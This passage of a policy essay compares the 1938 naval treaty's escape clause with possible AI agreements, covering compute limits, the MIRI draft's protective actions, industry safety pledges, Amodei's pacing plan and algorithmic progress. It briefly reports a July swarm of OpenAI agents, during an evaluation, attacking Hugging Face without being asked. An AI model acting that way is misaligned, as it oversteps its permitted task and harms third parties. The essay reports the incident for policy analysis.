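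This left the three governments with a legal problem, because Article 25 required a ship and they had only Japan's refusal. In *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, a telegram titled by its file number, American Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1938) told the London embassy that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limits. A note in the margin records President Roosevelt's approval. According to Johnson, in *500.A15A5 Construction/124*, the French representative said that France had also been unable to establish that Japan was building such ships, and warned of grave consequences for France if the limit were removed.

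Hull preferred Article 26, the clause about other changes of circumstances, because he thought it less vulnerable legally. Japan's secrecy does fit that article's condition for use better. But as worded, Article 26 only lets a party change its building programme for the current year, and it does not mention the 35,000-ton limit. In a later telegram, *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, Hull accepted Article 25 and proposed justifying its use by saying that Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

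The suspicion was right. *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, far beyond what the other governments expected. A stricter standard of evidence would have kept the members bound by the limit when Japan was already building a ship nearly twice that size.

Japan might have done better by lying, because a false declaration could have delayed the treaty members' response for months. Around the start of March, its ambassador in London asked what assurances would satisfy the members. The Foreign Office said that Japan would have to declare that it was not building ships over the limits and did not intend to, give figures for its largest ships and guns, and warn of any change. It did not ask for inspections. Johnson reported that Britain was even willing to keep the figures from the public. Officials had little hope for the talks, and nothing came of them.

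By 1 April Britain and the United States had formally invoked the clause. The China Mail (1938) reported that the two notes were almost identical, except that the American one also reserved the right to use guns larger than 16 inches. France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded it. Japanese naval circles, quoted in Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, regretted the American decision and said Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did, although *Yamato* had by then been under construction for nearly five months.

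The parties spent the next three months arguing about a new limit. The United States wanted none, since it did not know what Japan was building. Britain and France feared that having no limit would set off a race in Europe. Kennedy, the American ambassador, wrote in his account of a meeting on 12 April (*500.A15A5 Construction/154*) that British officials would have preferred almost any reasonable limit, even a high one, to none. Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union and would soon have to tell them what it planned to build.

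Britain preferred a limit of 42,000 tons, according to an April newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The Americans eventually agreed to name a figure, but in the U.S. State Department's *500.A15A5 Construction/154* they gave 45,000 tons as the lowest limit they could accept. When Britain pressed them again, in the department's *500.A15A5 Construction/167* they offered a choice between 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns and no agreed limit.

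Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol setting a limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938, the day the three months ran out. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) records that the head of the British navy ministry told Parliament this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest limit the three could agree on. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. Britain also announced that it would not build ships above 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped that the other European powers would do the same.

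### What survived

The treaty stayed in force after members first used its safeguard. It still limited guns to 16 inches, restricted aircraft carriers and submarines, and required members to share building plans. Italy joined in December 1938. The United States ordered no battleship above 45,000 tons while the new limit was in force, although its designers also could not have made a fast, well-armed battleship much larger and still fit it through the Panama Canal. After war broke out in Europe, the United States designed battleships of more than 60,000 tons but never finished any.

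The members never restored the 35,000-ton limit. The clause allowed them to depart from it for as long as the treaty lasted, and had no provision for bringing it back if the outsider stopped. The new limit was also too low to match the ships Japan was building, because the members had guessed at their size and underestimated it.

The members of the naval treaties were also not watching all the countries they needed to. Germany had promised Britain that it would obey the same limits, and it said its battleship *Bismarck* was 35,000 tons when it was really over 41,000. The treaties had no inspectors, and a safeguard against outsiders does not help much if members cannot check on the countries that have promised to comply.

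Germany denounced its naval agreement with Britain in a memorandum of 27 April 1939, listed in the British government's *British War Blue Book*. When war began that September, Britain and France could suspend their obligations under Article 24, and the limits ceased to matter. The clause on ships built by outsiders had kept the remaining members together for the 14 months since the protocol. It is hard to say how long it would have continued to do so in peacetime, since the treaty was due to expire in 1942.

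### Does an escape clause make an agreement last?

Allowing members to break a limit temporarily can strengthen it. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) explain why in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, using trade agreements. Governments that promise low tariffs do not know how much pressure for protection they will later face at home. Under a rigid agreement, a government facing heavy pressure breaks its promise and the agreement collapses. An escape clause lets it raise tariffs for a while, in exchange for accepting a penalty, and then return to the agreement.

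Suppose, with made-up numbers, that keeping the agreement alive is worth 30 to a government. In most years it could gain 4 by exceeding the limit, but in one bad year out of ten it could gain 40. If exceeding the limit ends the agreement, the government complies until the first bad year and then leaves, since 40 is more than 30. If it could instead exceed the limit for a year by giving up 10, it would still comply in ordinary years, when it would gain only 4. In a bad year it would exceed the limit, net 30 and keep the agreement, which is worth another 30.

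The penalty for using the escape clause has to be between 4 and 30. If it were lower, the government would use the clause every year, and if it were higher, the government would rather break the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that an escape clause makes states more willing to sign, because they would not be trapped in a bad agreement. A government that openly accepts the penalty also shows the other members that it intends to return to compliance.

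Article 25 placed little burden on a party that used it. The party had to wait three months, give its reasons and accept that the others could build larger ships too, but it did not have to compensate them. The argument for temporary escape also assumes that the pressure to escape will pass. Pressure from a lobby may fade after an election, but *Yamato* was going to be in service for decades. An outsider's AI model could be just as lasting a problem, so the argument fits AI less well than it fits tariffs.

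Conditions on exceeding the limit could still be useful in an AI agreement. A member that exceeded it might have to admit inspectors from the other members and share its safety findings with them. This would discourage a government that only wanted an excuse to exceed the limit, and it would be a fairly small burden on one that was really worried about the outsider.

### An illustration for AI

The naval clause might translate to AI as follows, though no draft agreement contains such a clause. Suppose members may not train models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and an outsider trains one with 10^25.

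The outsider's 10,000 H100 chips run at 40% of their rated speed, so together they perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in 29 days. The three-month wait in Article 25 was about a sixteenth of the time *Yamato* took from the start of construction to entering service, which was just over four years. The same share of a 29-day training run is less than two days. If members had to wait three months, the outsider could finish three such runs before any member was allowed to start one.

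Members could catch up quickly, though. One with 100,000 H100s could do the same run in about three days, so it would have time to wait for good evidence as long as it kept the chips available. But it could break the agreement just as quickly, so the other members would want inspectors at its data centres the whole time.

Evidence would be harder to get than in 1938. A battleship under construction sits in a dock for years, yet nobody outside Japan knew how large *Yamato* was. Ten thousand H100 chips need about 14 megawatts, no more than an ordinary commercial data centre uses. It is difficult to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. A training run may also end before an intelligence agency has finished its report on it.

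It would therefore help if members could act while an outsider is still preparing to build. The naval clause allowed this in a way, since it covered ships that an outsider had authorised as well as ships it had built. For AI, the closest equivalent is a large stock of unmonitored chips. About 5,000 H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in two months.

| Choice | Article 25, as used in 1938 | Illustrative AI clause |
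|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | An outsider trains above 10^24 FLOP, or keeps 5,000 H100s and refuses inspection |
| Evidence | No stated standard; members relied on reports and a refusal to answer | The agreement's technical body finds the trigger more likely than not |
| Notice | Three months | Ten days |
| Consultation | Members try to keep departures small | The same, starting within a day |
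| Departure | Whatever each party considers necessary, then 45,000 tons by agreement | One joint run of up to 10^25 FLOP at a monitored site |
| Return | None | Permission lapses after six months unless members renew it |

The chip trigger would catch some innocent states. A country could easily have 5,000 H100s for its banks and universities, and might refuse inspectors out of pride or to protect commercial secrets, just as Japan claimed to have its own reasons for silence. So a refusal should probably lead to consultations, with the technical body deciding whether there is enough other evidence. The body would need to be able to decide without unanimity, because under the MIRI draft the United States or China could veto a finding against a friendly state.

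How far members may depart from the limit matters more than the other choices. Article 25 let every party respond as it saw fit, and the members then had to negotiate a new ceiling in a hurry while the most worried member held out for a high one. Setting the ceiling in advance avoids that negotiation. But if the outsider goes on to 10^26, the members face the same decision again at a limit ten times higher, and each use of the clause makes the next seem more normal.

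Returning to the old limit would also achieve less than it did for ships. The Washington powers scrapped dozens of battleships, but members that trained a 10^25 model and then returned to 10^24 would still have the model and what they learned from making it.

### Is matching the outsider any use?

Britain and the United States feared being outgunned by Japan's battleships, not battleships themselves, so building larger ships of their own restored some of their security. Whether matching an outsider's AI would do the same for members of an AI agreement depends on what they fear.

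Matching the outsider makes sense if members fear that it will use AI to attack or coerce them. A member with much weaker models might be unable to find the holes in its software before the outsider used its own models to find them. But if members fear an AI that escapes human control, another builder only adds another chance of disaster. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each builder has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nine members all respond to one outsider by building too, the risk rises from 5% to about 40%. A single joint project would keep it just under 10%, which is why the illustrative clause provides for a joint run, but even that nearly doubles the risk the outsider created.

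A safeguarding clause could still forbid all training but release members from other duties. For example, it could let them use more chips to run existing models for cyber defence, or spend more on security research that the agreement had restricted. This would give some protection against a hostile outsider without creating a new and more powerful model. It would probably not satisfy a government that expected the outsider to gain a decisive military advantage, and that government might leave the agreement.

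Because Scher and colleagues fear losing control of AI, their draft gives members no right to match what an outsider builds. Members would try to stop the outsider's project. If trade restrictions and sanctions fail, the last measure in the overview is "Disrupt ASI development if needed".

### The MIRI draft's protective actions

Such measures, called *protective actions* in the draft agreement, can include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing AI chips, and military strikes on hardware or facilities. A party may take them against another party or an outsider if there is credible evidence that the target is violating, or is about to violate, the agreement's rules by developing or deploying superintelligence.

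Under the draft, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must try to limit harm to civilians, and may not use the action to take territory, change a government or seize resources. The state that acts must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the danger has passed. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

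These conditions are sensible in principle but hard to apply to the illustrative outsider. Its 10^25 FLOP run is ten times the limit but only about twice the size of the run behind gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone could already download in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Better algorithms would make a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable than gpt-oss-120B, but bombing a data centre over it would be hard to call proportionate. The limit is deliberately far below the point at which anyone expects superintelligence, so many violations would justify sanctions but few would justify force. It is unclear who could tell from outside whether a particular project justified force.

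Time is another difficulty, because 29 days is too short for a government to apply sanctions, see whether they work and go to the Security Council. If members learned of the project only after training had begun, they would either be too late or have to invoke the exception for emergencies. If this happened often, force would no longer be a last resort in practice. Members would have several more months if they detected the construction of the data centre or the purchase of the chips.

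The legal objection is that members cannot authorise an attack on a state that has not joined. The UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it overrides any other treaty. The draft appeals to self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. But Article 51 of the Charter refers to an armed attack. Governments that accept self-defence before an attack usually say the attack has to be imminent, and a training run that might produce something dangerous in a year or two is far from imminent. Members can promise each other not to retaliate, but that does not waive the rights of a state that has not joined.

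When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The raid may also have failed to hold back Iraq's weapons programme. Some historians think the programme was half-hearted before the attack and became larger and more secret afterwards. Others think Iraq would have pursued a bomb anyway and that the raid gained time. An AI project would be easier to rebuild in secret than a reactor if its researchers and some of its chips survived an attack.

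Sabotage carries less risk of war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without killing anyone. Iran replaced them fairly quickly, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to a couple of years. A similar attack could ruin a training run or damage a data centre's cooling system. This might give the members a few months to negotiate, but the outsider would then have good reason to distrust them.

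The risk of escalation depends mostly on the target. A strike on a data centre in a small country would be illegal and dangerous, but the United States and China could carry it out. A strike in Russia or India could start a war between nuclear powers. Defenders of the draft can reply that a clear threat would rarely need to be carried out, because no government would spend billions of dollars on a facility that it expected to lose. That reply is most convincing for states that could not retaliate, which are also the states that sanctions would be most likely to stop.

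The last objection is that members might act on a false alarm. In 1938 the members acted on weak evidence and were right. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after claiming to be sure that it had chemical and biological weapons, and found no active programme. If Britain and the United States had been wrong about Japan when they raised the battleship limit, they would have wasted money and perhaps weakened restraint in Europe. Attacking a data centre that turned out to be running only a company's chatbot could kill the people working there and start a war.

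A clause could require more evidence for more severe responses. Suspicion and a refusal to answer might be enough for consultations and a halt to chip sales, as they were enough to raise the battleship limit. Sabotage might need a finding by the technical body, and a military strike might need evidence that states outside the coalition had been able to examine. The MIRI draft's single test of credible evidence leaves more to the judgement of the state that wants to act. A higher standard would prevent some mistaken attacks, but an outsider that hid its work well could finish before the members had enough evidence to act. Scher and colleagues would regard acting too late as the worse mistake, given how likely they think extinction is. A government that thinks extinction much less likely would have good reason to prefer the stricter test.

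## How are AI developers handled that have not signed?

A treaty applies to a company only through a state with jurisdiction over it, so it does not cover companies in states that have not joined. A company can also voluntarily commit to a rule, whatever its government does, but the companies unwilling to do so may be the ones that most need a limit.

Jurisdiction rests mainly on territory and nationality. A state can make rules for anyone operating within its borders and for its own citizens and companies abroad. But it cannot send its police abroad to enforce those rules unless the other state agrees.

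### Can a developer escape by moving?

The MIRI draft's ban on funding or assisting restricted research applies both within members' territory and to their citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise requires members to apply its prohibitions to their nationals anywhere in the world. In October 2022 the United States also forbade its citizens and permanent residents to help make advanced chips in China without a licence, and American engineers at Chinese chip companies began to stop work within days.

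Suppose an American laboratory with 200 researchers moves to a country outside the agreement, and 150 of them are citizens of member states. Those 150 would be committing a crime under their home countries' laws if they continued their work. The host country would probably not extradite them, because that normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. But they could not safely visit their families or keep savings in a member state. The laboratory would also lose its American investors and suppliers. The other 50 researchers could continue, and so could anyone who changed citizenship. Gerald Yin, the head of a Chinese chip-equipment company, had given up his American citizenship by 2025.

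The ban would make moving expensive, but a rich government could pay most of the cost. The government would have more trouble replacing the people, since so few have the skills.

A home government may have other ways to control a company that moves abroad. The Chinese start-up Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Within weeks, the Chinese government was investigating whether the sale broke its technology export rules.

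A laboratory in exile could do a lot of damage without training a large model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. If the exiles published something comparable, a model that used to need 7 × 10^24 FLOP could be trained with just under 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit. Members could forbid their own developers to use the new method, and the draft provides for inspectors to check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, but the host country would have no such inspectors.

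Governments can do even less about models that are already public. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model or train it further. A court can order a website to take the weights down, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues largely accept this limit. Their draft concentrates on preventing new training, and they say that controlling the use of existing models would require more invasive measures.

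Measures to stop people from running or further training published models would have to be very invasive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B runs on a single H100. The draft agreement leaves up to 16 H100s unsupervised, and 16 running at half their rated speed could do 10^23 FLOP of further training, the draft's limit for an existing model, in about five months. This is tolerable only as long as no public model is dangerous. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model the day before the agreement took effect, jurisdiction over that developer would no longer help much. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development early.

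### The Seoul commitments

No state currently caps the size of training runs, so much depends on what developers promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

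Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. Latecomers are common in such arrangements because joining requires little. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) announced that eight more companies had joined an earlier set of American commitments, two months after the first seven. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open models, did not join the Seoul commitments, though both signed a separate Chinese set in December 2024.

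Some signatories met their commitments late or not at all. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Nothing happened to the signatories that published no framework, because the commitments include no penalties and no body to hear complaints. A developer that signed and did nothing therefore risked some embarrassment but was otherwise in much the same position as one that never signed.

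### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based and whether or not it has signed the code. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, covers only the most capable ones. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one of these unless its developer can show otherwise.

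Signing the code mainly makes it easier for developers to deal with the regulator. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and the Commission may take a signature into account when it sets a fine. The office also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet done everything in the code as acting in good faith.

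A developer that refuses to sign the code still has every duty in the Act. It has to show by other adequate means that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the code's copyright rules an overreach, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act's copyright and transparency requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code.

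For a year, refusing to sign carried little risk, because the Commission could not yet enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to tell whether the AI Office will be harder on developers that did not sign, and the American government may well object if it is.

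A developer can still avoid the Act by staying out of Europe. In 2025 Meta did not license its Llama 4 models to individuals or companies based in the EU. Meta lost some customers, but it could still build the models, and people elsewhere could still use them. Controlling a market is a reasonably good way to enforce rules about how companies sell AI but a poor way to limit what they create.

### The White House accord

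The one-page accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026 is not backed by any law. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays other reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested the accord at a state dinner for Xi and then drafted it. OpenAI's president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia also signed it.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the signatories promise. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns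 day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord contains no common testing method, no limit on capabilities and no promise to stop.

The White House AI accord does not oblige developers that have not signed it to do anything. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a sentence that makes "every company" responsible for developing its technology safely, but the commitment covers only "each of our companies", meaning the six that signed. Other developers would come under the controls only if Congress or a regulator acted on a later suggestion that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

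Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies train their own large models and rent computing power to other developers, so their missing signatures matter more than those of most guests.

US officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Microsoft helped found the forum in 2023 and Amazon joined it in 2024, so both may end up helping to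 write the accord's standards even though neither signed it.

A smaller developer might want to follow the rules without having any say in them, but it can do that only if it can read them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories objected in August when the US government kept the rules of a separate voluntary scheme for reviewing models private.

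| | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in | 20 companies, some of them Chinese | Most large Western developers, without Meta and with xAI only in part | Six American companies |
| Main promise | Publish a framework, and stop if risks pass its thresholds | Use the code's methods to comply with the AI Act | Monitoring, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee |
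| If a signatory does not deliver | Bad publicity | Orders and fines under the Act | Bad publicity |
| If a developer does not sign | Nothing | The same legal duties and more questions | Nothing, unless the terms become law |

Most of the big developers have joined at least one agreement. Meta joined the Seoul commitments and the White House accord but refused to sign the EU code, while Microsoft signed the code but did not join the accord. DeepSeek has joined none of the three, but it is subject to Chinese law, which requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The Chinese government could therefore impose a training limit on DeepSeek far more effectively than any pledge could.

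### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' own safety frameworks often contain something like the safeguarding clauses in the naval treaties. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it rigorously confirms what the rival did, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

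Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. The September 2025 version describes some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because they achieve little if only one developer adopts them. Whether the company adopts them itself "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This wording does not require a triggering event, such as a rival releasing something dangerous, and Google DeepMind does not have to announce that it is using the clause.

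Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. Much like OpenAI's clause, a footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

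| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What releases the company | A rival releases or develops a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | No significant lead over competitors |
| What changes | Safeguards can fall, but must stay above the rival's | Some measures may not apply | No duty to pause |
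| Who decides | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |

The reasoning behind all three is that a careful company can make things worse by stopping alone. It loses revenue and researchers, and careless companies take its place. In Anthropic's words, "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and each country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

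A conditional promise can also be more honest. A company that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure misleads everyone by making it, and a company afraid of being trapped might make no promise at all. Rosendorff and Milner make the same argument for escape clauses in trade agreements.

The objection to the clauses is that they let the least careful developer set the standard for every company, without any of the others breaking its word. If one developer drops its safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own to slightly above that level. Google DeepMind can then point to two companies without similar measures, and a fourth company can point to three. A company under commercial pressure also has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are reckless, and it can seldom see their safeguards well enough to be sure. The naval clause required governments to notify each other, wait three months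 and consult, whereas none of the company clauses has a waiting period or requires consultation with rivals.

The "small incremental risk" argument is fairly good for misuse but much weaker for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model gains little from a second model that would also help. But each badly controlled system adds its own chance of disaster, as it does when states match an outsider. Companies could therefore keep the exception for safeguards against misuse and drop it for safeguards against an AI that escapes. None of the three texts makes this distinction, although OpenAI's test of overall risk might lead to the same result if OpenAI applied it honestly.

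Legislation does not automatically remove these ways out. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the state can fine large developers that do not follow their own published frameworks. But a company that uses an exception written into its framework is still following the framework.

### Amodei's proposal for pacing

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, published a plan in September for AI companies to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training. One reason is that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

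Amodei's plan has three steps, which treat refusal differently. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Amodei asks governments to require the other frontier companies to match it, so a company that declined would face a legal requirement if a government agreed to impose one. Embedded evaluators would also help with the weakness of the conditional clauses, because they could establish what safeguards a rival actually has.

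In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law is an obvious problem, since rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A company that refused would take customers from those that agreed, so this step probably also needs legislation.

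In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published two months later, describes this step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". So a country that declined would be denied chips, as in the proposed trade restrictions between states, and the democracies would rely on their lead.

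The American lead is probably not long enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the American lead is seven months, as Finke estimates, and American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies do not slow at all. The Chinese companies catch up after 14 months. The Americans make seven months' progress in that time, so they gain seven months. Slowing down more gently takes longer but gains the same seven months, because a country can gain only as much time as its lead before it is overtaken. Export controls might lengthen the lead, and a slower American frontier might slow Chinese developers too, if they partly learn from American models. Otherwise, gaining a year or two requires China to slow down as well.

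Amodei's rivals quickly agreed in general terms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed pacing and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorses the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not address the danger Amodei is most worried about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so withholding a product from customers would not have stopped them.

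In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. If the leaders negotiate a slowdown among themselves, it could protect their position against smaller competitors, whether or not they intend it to.

The sequel answers part of this objection by proposing legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. Such a law would bind every frontier developer in the United States, including those that signed nothing. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it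 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is too optimistic, slowing down may not be enough.

The governments were less receptive than the companies. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The export controls make that accusation easy to make. Amodei could reply that American companies could not slow down at all without the controls, but the Chinese government would have little reason to find this reassuring.

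## How are the limits reviewed and eventually lifted?

A limit set in FLOP, whether governments or companies agree on it, gets weaker every year as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP must drop to 10^24/*r*^*t* after *t* years to hold ability constant. If *r* is 3, the limit must fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years and 10^22 after about 4.2 years. If *r* is 6, it must reach 10^22 after 2.6 years. If the members leave it at 10^24, developers could by then legally train models as capable as those that took 10^26 FLOP when the agreement began.

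A limit of 10^22 would be hard to enforce. The MIRI draft begins monitoring at that level, and the 16 H100 chips that anyone may keep unsupervised could reach it in about two weeks at half their rated speed. The chip allowance therefore has to shrink along with the limit. If it shrinks threefold a year, it falls from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, so inspectors would have to look for single chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits on computation to eventually become unworkable if this decline continues, for example once one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

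### How fast does a limit decay?

Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from 2024 research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues later tried another method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combining results from 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They used families of Llama models, which Meta trained with the same recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much ability extra computation adds. They attribute the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods. Their central estimate for this remaining improvement is sixfold a year, but the range runs from one (no improvement) to 50. Llama 2 alone suggests fourfold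 and Llama 3.1 alone suggests twentyfold, and they do not know why the two differ so much.

The highest estimate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold per year among models from 2023 to 2025. Matching existing abilities with less computation is roughly what an outsider would be trying to do. Commenters on the LessWrong version discussed whether a few inefficient models had inflated the result, but levels of ability that leave those models out still show falls of 16- to 26-fold.

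A cap on training compute might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured progress may have happened only because developers kept making their runs bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, progress is very roughly half as fast as the usual estimate. The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger, so this is weak evidence about how fast progress would be under the cap.

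| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a 10^24 limit must be 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, at 10^18 FLOP | About 1.9-fold | 7.2 years |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 years (1.2 years to never) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Negotiators therefore cannot write a reliable schedule of cuts in advance. They need a way to measure the decay as it happens and to change the limit when they find they were wrong.

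### Why progress outside the agreement matters

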